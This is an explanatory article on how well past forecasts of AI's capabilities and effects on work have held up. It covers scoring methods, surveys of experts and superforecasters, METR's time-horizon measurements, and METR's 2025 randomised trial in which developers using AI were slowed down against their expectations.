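# How Accurate Were Forecasts of AI's Near-Term Effect on Work?

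## How a forecast of AI's effect on work is scored

Economists, machine-learning researchers, managers and ordinary users have spent years predicting how artificial intelligence would affect work. Their predictions covered what AI systems would be able to do, how many hours the systems would save, how much more firms would produce, which jobs would shrink, and how fast AI would improve once it helped build its successors. The dates for many of these predictions have now passed, so it is possible to check how far off they were and in which direction.

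The predictions fall into five linked categories. The first is capability, which is what an AI system can do under test conditions. The second is how long a worker takes to do a task with the system available. The third is a firm's finished output, and the fourth is employment in an occupation or a whole economy. The fifth is the pace of AI research, which is itself a kind of work and feeds back into capability.

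Pass-through is the share of a gain on single tasks that shows up in a firm's finished output or employment. Suppose a programmer spends 30% of the week writing code, and AI halves the time this takes. The week's work now fits into 85% of the week, a productivity gain of about 18%. If the finished code then waits for the same two reviewers as before, the firm may ship nothing extra. A forecaster who correctly predicted that coding would take half the time could still be badly wrong about pass-through.

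Two forecasts that seem to clash can both be correct if one is about AI's capability and the other about its economic effect. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND, give the example of a researcher who expects human-level general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045. They similarly argue that automating more of the work in AI research may not speed up progress, because the automation may only be enough to maintain the current pace. A forecaster can also be wrong about capability but right about the economic effect. The economist Daron Acemoglu published a low estimate of AI's productivity effect in 2024. According to an updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in October 2026 that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step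 tasks on their own) had arrived faster than expected, but maintained that adoption in production was still slow.

### What counts as a case

The record includes a forecast if it was made before the outcome was known, it was specific enough to check, and the outcome was later measured. The measured outcome is called the forecast's resolution.

Recording a forecast before the outcome is known matters because of hindsight bias, people's tendency to feel afterward that they knew the result all along. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* describes a platform, launched by the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt, that collects predictions of research results before the studies begin. The three argue in *Predict science to improve science* that researchers usually judge how surprising a finding is only after seeing it.

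Many forecasts are too vague to score. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, had AI models predict the results of economics studies from the plans that researchers had registered beforehand. Every question needed an identifiable intervention, an outcome, a population and a numerical scale, as well as a period and a treatment arm where the plan gave them. The plans for 39 papers yielded 14,103 such questions. Only 5,307 had a matching result in the finished papers, and 1,459 of those passed further checks on units and on whether the result answered the question. These questions came from formal research plans, whereas an interview remark that AI will "transform office work within five years" would not qualify as a question at all, because it gives no numerical scale.

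Many forecasts are specific but can't be scored because their outcomes aren't known yet. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the next batch comes due in 2030. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of human-level general AI have resolved, so nobody has a track record on that question.

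People's estimates of what AI has already done for them differ from forecasts. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities and their effects, asked 349 technical workers in early 2026 how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. Only the last figure is a forecast, and its date has not arrived. The other two are self-estimates of the past and present, but they still matter for forecasting because someone who misjudges last year's gain will probably base next year's prediction on that mistake. A new survey in March 2027 would only check the forecast against another self-estimate.

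### Bias, calibration and the Brier score

Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction, too high or too low. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right.

A forecaster might give a 20% chance to each of ten statements of the form "an AI system will pass this test by December". If two come true, the forecaster is well calibrated on this set. If five come true, the probabilities were too low, and the forecaster is biased towards underestimating AI. A second forecaster might give five of the same events a 90% chance and the other five a 10% chance, and so expect five to happen in total. If three of the first group and two of the second happen, the total matches and the forecaster shows no bias. The calibration is still poor, because the events given a 90% chance happened 60% of the time and those given a 10% chance happened 40% of the time.

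The Brier score puts a number on this. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over all questions is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. A 20% forecast of something that happens scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A 20% forecast of something that does not happen scores 0.04. Ten forecasts at 20%, two of which come true, therefore average (2 × 0.64 + 8 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.16. With five coming true the average is 0.34. The bold colleague gets 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 available to anyone who says 50% every time.

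The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to state anything except their honest probability. The original version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the version common today. Ten real forecasts scored 0.19 on it. It rained on three of those ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones, so calibration alone is not enough, and a forecast's score should be compared with that of a simple alternative.

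Ten forecasts are also a small sample. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20% to each of ten independent events will see four or more of them happen about 12% of the time, by chance. Questions about AI are seldom independent. One unexpectedly strong model can settle several of them at once, in which case ten misses are closer to one as evidence of the forecaster's skill.

### From time saved to a multiplier

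Most forecasts about work come without probabilities. They are quantities, and people state them in units that are easy to confuse.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the trial in which developers expected a speed-up and AI slowed them down, expressed the effect as a percentage change in time:

S = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

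The speed multiplier is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, or 1 ÷ (1 + S), where S is the fractional change in time when AI is used. A task that takes a quarter less time with AI has a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33x, and one that takes a quarter more time has a multiplier of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8x.

| Change in time with AI | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|
| 90% less | 10x |
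| 80% less | 5x |
| 50% less | 2x |
| 25% less | 1.33x |
| no change | 1x |
| 25% more | 0.8x |
| 100% more | 0.5x |

Everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish the two scales. "25% faster" can mean 25% less time or 25% more work per hour, which is 1.25x and saves only 20% of the time. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "speedup" loosely to mean a change in time.

The table also shows why percentage points are a poor measure of forecast error. A forecast of 25% less time misses by 50 points if the outcome is 25% more, and so does a forecast of 80% less if the outcome is 30% less. As speed multipliers, however, the first forecast (1.33x against an outcome of 0.8x) was too high by a factor of 1.7, and the second (5x against 1.43x) by a factor of 3.5. A project staffed on the second forecast would need 3.5 times the planned working time, compared with 1.7 times for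 the first.

Ordinary percentage errors treat overestimates and underestimates unequally. A forecast of 2x against an outcome of 1x is 100% too high, while a forecast of 1x against an outcome of 2x is only 50% too low, though both are off by a factor of two. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes this defect, in which swapping the forecast and the outcome changes the size of the error. The usual solution is to take the logarithm of the forecast divided by the outcome, which *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) lists as a symmetric, unit-free measure. In natural logarithms, the two errors are +0.69 and −0.69, so they cancel, as they should when testing whether forecasters lean one way. Averaging the raw ratios, 2 and 0.5, would give 1.25 and wrongly suggest that the forecasts were too high overall.

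Converting an average time saving into a multiplier gives an approximation. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to give a speedup of 1x or 4x expects 2.5x on average. That person also expects work to take either 100% or 25% of the original time, an average of 62.5%, which converts to 1.6x. Becker and colleagues warn that an expert's best guess for a ratio need not be the reciprocal of the best guess for its inverse. Percentage points remain the sensible unit for effects on employment or growth, which may well be zero or negative.

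### The missing comparison

A forecast about a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, is fairly easy to score. Someone runs the system and counts the correct answers. A forecast of AI's effect on work is harder to score because the effect is the difference between what happened with AI and what would have happened without it. Researchers can only estimate the second outcome, called the counterfactual, because it never took place.

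People find this hard to do in their heads. METR asked respondents about value in several wordings, and two that should have produced roughly equivalent answers produced noticeably different ones.

Measuring AI's effect is difficult partly because the speedup depends on which tasks are compared. An analyst might need eight hours to write a report without AI and six hours with it, then spend one more hour using AI to make an interactive dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. AI cut the time for all the work done from 18 hours to 7, a speed multiplier of 2.6x. For the report alone, which the analyst would have written anyway, it cut the time from 8 hours to 6, or 1.33x. If nobody much needed the dashboard, the lower number is nearer to the value multiplier, meaning how much more valuable the analyst's whole output is with AI than without it. This shift towards tasks that AI makes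 quick, called task substitution, can raise measured speed more than value. In a separate analysis of coding transcripts, METR (2026) estimated time savings of roughly 1.5x to 13x on tasks that seven of its staff did with an AI coding agent, and treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

The further an outcome is along the causal chain, the harder it is to tell what would have happened without AI. If employment in an occupation falls after its workers start using AI, interest rates or a slump in demand may have contributed. If AI research speeds up, the reason may be that laboratories bought more computing power, so the speedup caused by AI has to be stated separately from the total.

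A randomised trial is the cleanest way to supply the missing comparison. It assigns AI to workers or tasks at random. With enough workers or tasks, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their results estimates the effect of AI. That estimate is for the people, tasks and tools in the trial, and AI tools change quickly.

Even a trial can suffer from a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those left out. When METR (2026) ran a second trial with software developers from August 2025, more of them declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so its estimate of the speed-up is likely too low.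 Surveys can err in the opposite direction. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed for its survey responded, and heavier users of AI reported larger gains. If heavy users were more willing to answer, the survey's averages are too high.

Forecasts about jobs often start from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. If AI could help with six of an occupation's ten equally time-consuming tasks, the occupation's exposure is 60%. Exposure describes only what AI could do, so a forecast of employment also needs a claim about what employers will do and by when.

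### Why famous cases can mislead

The best-known forecasts are a poor sample of all forecasts, because a confident prediction that got even the direction wrong makes a better story than one that was about right. METR (2025) expected the main chart from its own developer trial to be shared without the rest of the paper, and worried that readers would conclude that AI tools were useless in general. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra attention confidently wrong forecasts attract, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

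The remedy is to look for complete sets of forecasts that someone assembled without knowing how they would turn out. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, examined all 100 projects posted on a prediction platform between 2020 and 2024, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast was quite a good guide to the real effect. More confident forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, reported less encouraging results from five studies, in which 640 professionals did no better than simple rules such as "the intervention has no effect". The choice of studies may explain some of that difference, but it can hardly explain why forecasters overestimated the effects in both collections.

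## Forecasts of what AI systems would be able to do

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, provides a nearly complete set of this kind. The institute analysed all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, regardless of how well the forecasters had done on them. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in fields such as AI and climate. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on general questions, who usually had no expertise in AI. The tournament rewarded participants both for accuracy and for persuading each other.

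Both groups underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. Three of the questions were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects), and QuALITY (a test of understanding long passages). A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

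| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on the same advances in language models, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence against the forecasts than one miss would be. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures.

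Superforecasters overestimated progress on two climate technologies, which suggests that they are not sceptical about new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore be partly due to general optimism about their own field, as well as knowledge of it.

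Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants were no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions suited such rules because the questions asked about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

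The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. Taking the median improves accuracy because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it helps little when nearly everyone is wrong in the same direction, as they were about AI.

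### What machine-learning researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked a much larger group of specialists about specific milestones. In 2016 it surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Grace and colleagues published the answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* The project repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, with 2,778.

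Several of the 2016 milestones resembled tasks people are paid to do. The forecast dates below are the years by which the median answer gave a 50% chance of success.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Approximately reached |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2022 |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 |
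| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022–23 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2024 | unclear |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | later than forecast |

Nobody ran an official test for these milestones, so the right-hand column uses the release dates of systems that could plausibly do the task, such as OpenAI's Codex for code, its Whisper model for speech, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 for essays and translation. A stricter judge could move any of the dates by a year or more. The essay milestone, for example, also required getting past plagiarism detectors.

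With that allowance, the forecasts for text, speech and code were about one to four years too late, which is respectable for predictions made eight or ten years ahead. The laundry forecast was too early, since robots that folded clothes in demonstrations in 2024 were still slower than people. Telephone banking is the milestone closest to an actual job. It is also the hardest to judge, because its wording covered one-off requests and required that the system annoy customers no more than a human operator would.

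The researchers were much less accurate about a milestone they thought was distant. They expected AI to reach the milestone for the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, well above the best human entrant.

The wording of the questions in AI Impacts' surveys also changed the answers, sometimes by decades. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. In 2016 the medians were about 45 years away for tasks and about 120 years away for occupations. In 2023 they were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.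 People seem to think of a whole job differently, perhaps picturing the clients, responsibility or regulations that go with it, even though the question was only about whether automation would be feasible.

The form of the answer had a subtler effect on the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, while others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The second method produced later dates. For example, someone who named 2040 as the 50% year might give a probability of only 30% when asked directly about 2040. Any single date quoted from these surveys therefore partly reflects the wording of the question. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release, the median date by which AI would be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for every occupation 48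 years earlier.

### One year ahead

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast that year's AI results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents were early in their careers, and 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI. The group was recruited through a newsletter and social media and was unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

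Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column below shows how often it did.

| Question | Level at time of forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
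| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

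The benchmark forecasts were well calibrated. About 81% of the ranges across the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly the 80% that good calibration requires. However, the 684 ranges covered only five outcomes, and only about a third of respondents gave any range.

Some of the accuracy came from OpenAI announcing its o3 model while the survey was open. The announcement raised the best known score from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. The overall median was near-perfect partly because it combined the two groups.

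Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they reasonably expected laboratories to train specifically for it and scores to climb quickly towards the ceiling. But only 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark, so a forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

Forecasts for Cybench were too low for different reasons. Some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, because the tasks looked hard. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability, so their forecasts could have been too low even if they were right about the capability.

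Even these outcomes were measured imperfectly. The RE-Bench result came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models were not tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. On FrontierMath, OpenAI reported o3's starting score, but Epoch AI measured the final score. Epoch's own test of o3 had given a slightly lower result, 18.7%.

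The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. All three happened. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

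Among the commercial and technical questions, the forecast for revenue had the largest error, too low by a factor of 1.9. Part of the error came from an outdated baseline. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from the correct base would have produced about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly half of the error for anyone who took it as current. The rest came from underestimating growth. Revenue rose to about 4.8 times its starting level in a year, while many respondents had assumed two or three times.

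### Time horizons

Benchmarks scored in percentages run out of room, since no score can pass 100%. METR devised a measure without that ceiling. A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating success to task length. In its simplest form the curve is

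p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. The 80% time horizon is the length at which p(t) = 0.8, which works out at h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 2/3, it is an eighth. Two forecasts of "the time horizon" can therefore differ several-fold and still agree, if one uses 50% and the other 80%.

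The hours measure how long a task takes a person, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, published a forecast of AI models' 50% time horizon on 14 January 2026. The best model measured by then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent progress looked faster, her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

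Seven weeks later, Cotra withdrew that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She reported that METR had estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model could do 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

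By May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's summary that the newest models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months.

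If a working week means 40 hours, Cotra's January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her March revision was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. If the reported pace continued for six more weeks, the figure would reach about 52 hours by the end of December. Both forecasts would then be off by a factor of about two, in opposite directions, and the figure would be above the top of her January range.

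That comparison requires precise measurements of time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. A forecast of hours that is off by a factor of 1.7 is within that margin, so forecasts of the growth rate are the better test of skill.

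Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated time horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extrapolated from progress in the easier range might have overestimated later progress.

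Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI specialists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

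The record had already passed the public's median, with almost eight months to go, and was within half an hour of the other two. The question closes at the end of December, so it has no final score yet. But the record can only rise, and given the growth METR reported in November, all three medians were very likely too low.

The panel seems to have underestimated how fast time horizons were growing. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December is one doubling every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. By spring 2026 that estimate was out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's enlarged task set, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The panel's longer-term forecast has the same problem. Its median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by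 2030, and its median superforecaster by 2028. Starting from the May result, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

### Why the misses lean low

An outdated growth rate would explain much of the pattern, including why forecasts for one year ahead look better than forecasts for several, because the error compounds over time. Suppose that a capability doubles every four months and a forecaster assumes seven. That mistake makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 14 after three, even if the forecaster is equally skilful at both.

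The evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks, because the one-year and three-year forecasts came from different people. The AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and had high expectations for it, while the 2022 tournament included many generalists, so some of the gap must reflect who was answering. But within the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected this later.

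Scoring long-range forecasts before their dates arrive also creates a selection effect, because it can reveal underestimates of AI progress but not overestimates. A 2016 forecast that AI would match the best Putnam entrants in 2050 has already proved too late, but if it had been too early, nobody would know until after 2050. The tournament's Olympiad question has the same problem. It asked for the year in which AI would win a gold medal, so it could be scored in 2025 only because AI had already reached that level. The AI Digest's questions avoid the problem because they all asked about 2025. The tournament's three benchmark questions also avoid it, because they asked about scores and could have revealed errors in either direction. On those three alone, the experts still gave the results an average probability of only 30%, and the superforecasters 12%, which is better evidence of bias than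 the Putnam forecast.

Some forecasts have also been too optimistic. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* at what had seemed a reasonably compelling case for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5's horizon had just been measured at little more than a quarter of that. Progress had sped up without a sudden jump, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 days in 2024. Expecting a leap in 2025 because earlier forecasts had been too low would have produced a larger error than extending the trend.

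### Whether the scores overstate usefulness

Many critics accept that benchmark scores have risen as fast as forecast, or faster, but deny that we can infer much about work from them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how their models performed on real tasks inside the companies. Naam put the frontier 80% horizon at 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026. He calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of roughly 12 and 9 minutes. He makes the same complaint about AI 2027, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress.

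Those ratios are inflated, or at least uncertain, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from models' scores on a general capability index, and METR never measured it. The 3 hours 6 minutes that METR did measure in May is about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. That comparison is also rough because the models differ, but a fifteenfold gap would still be large.

METR itself gives reasons to expect one. Its testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a task rated at two hours would take a new hire about that long but might take someone who knows the project much less. The original tasks had clear instructions and answers that a computer could check. When METR had people judge the agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable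 Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful.

Epoch AI cites revenue as evidence against the view that models became impressive without becoming useful. People who were more bullish about AI than almost anyone else predicted benchmark results well but expected only about half the actual revenue. If models had not become useful, customers should have been slow to pay for them, and forecasters who trusted benchmarks should have overestimated sales.

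This is good evidence that customers found the systems worth buying. It is weaker evidence of how much work the systems did, because what buyers pay can differ from what they gain. A company may subscribe because of a promising demonstration, and a worker may get far more from a tool than its monthly price. The three companies' combined revenue of $30.4 billion was also equal to only about a tenth of one per cent of American output, so it could be twice the forecast without visibly affecting national productivity or employment.

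## The 2025 trial in which developers expected a speed-up and were slowed down

Timing people at their ordinary work with and without AI is a more direct way than benchmark scores or revenue to measure how much work AI does. METR did this with experienced programmers in the first half of 2025, and asked them and two groups of outside experts to predict the result. All three groups expected AI to save about a quarter of the time or more, but the work took longer with AI.

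### How the trial worked

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to well-known open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They found the developers through professional contacts, online forums and the code-hosting site GitHub, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code.

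Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split large ones where possible so that each would take two hours or less. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. After they had recorded both estimates, a random draw with even odds determined whether they could use AI on the task. Defining the tasks in advance avoids a weakness of earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise both counts even when developers get no more work done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split the same work into smaller pieces.

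The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. On 110 of them, developers could use search engines but no generative AI. On the other 136, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none. They mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then available. METR taught each developer the basics of Cursor in a half-hour call.

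The developers reported their own active working time, including time spent on changes after a colleague reviewed the code but not time spent waiting for the review. They also recorded their screens so the researchers could check these reports. On the tasks with both measures, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by the developers' reports.

A comparison of the raw averages has tasks taking 34% longer with AI. That is unfair to AI, because chance had given it somewhat harder tasks. Developers had expected those tasks to take 116 minutes on average without AI, against 106 minutes for the others. Becker and colleagues corrected for the difference with a regression:

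log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

Here T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The effect of AI as a fractional change in time is e^β − 1. The estimate was a 19% increase in time, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Including F makes the estimate more precise, because much of the variation in working time comes from some tasks being bigger than others.

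### How far off the forecasts were

The table converts each group's average to a speed multiplier and divides it by the measured multiplier, 0.84x. The last column repeats the division using each end of the trial's 95% interval.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Speed multiplier | Too high by a factor of | Range of that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | 39% less | 1.63x | 1.9 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
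| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x | 1.9 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| The developers, beforehand | 24% less | 1.32x | 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x | 1.5 | 1.3 to 1.7 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x | | |

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) restates the same ratio as an error in the developers' forecasts, with tasks taking about 56% longer than expected. Programmers' well-known habit of underestimating how long their work will take can't explain the gap. As Newman (2025) points out in *Not So Fast*, the developers made their forecasts before knowing which tasks would get AI, so any general optimism about deadlines affects both groups of tasks equally.

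The forecasts also covered something slightly different from what the trial measured. The researchers asked developers to predict how long tasks would take if they used AI as well as they could, while the trial measured the effect of being allowed to use it. Developers never prompted an AI model in about one in six of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings the researchers analysed. If AI saved no time on those tasks and 24% on the rest, the expected saving would fall to about 20%, and the forecast error would fall from a factor of 1.6 to 1.5.

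At the end of the interval most favourable to AI, the slowdown was only 2%, but every group was still too optimistic by a factor of at least 1.3. The evidence that people overestimated AI is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. For this reason, METR considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but decided that this would give too little weight to the slowdown the researchers had measured.

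The economists were mainly academics and doctoral students at leading universities. The machine-learning experts came from universities and the companies building the most advanced AI. Becker and colleagues give no response rate, so it is hard to tell how representative either group was.

Both groups of experts knew what they were forecasting, because METR sent them a long briefing while the trial was still running and before it knew the result. The briefing explained how METR had recruited the developers, how the random assignment worked and what Cursor could do. It also gave the size and age of the projects and the share of developers who had used various tools before. For Cursor that share was 25%, a preliminary figure that METR later corrected to 44%, so the experts had reason to think the developers were less experienced with Cursor than they really were.

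METR paid the experts for accuracy. Most could earn up to $50, and about a third up to $100. The formula for the smaller prize was

$50 × (1 − (true multiplier − guessed multiplier)²)

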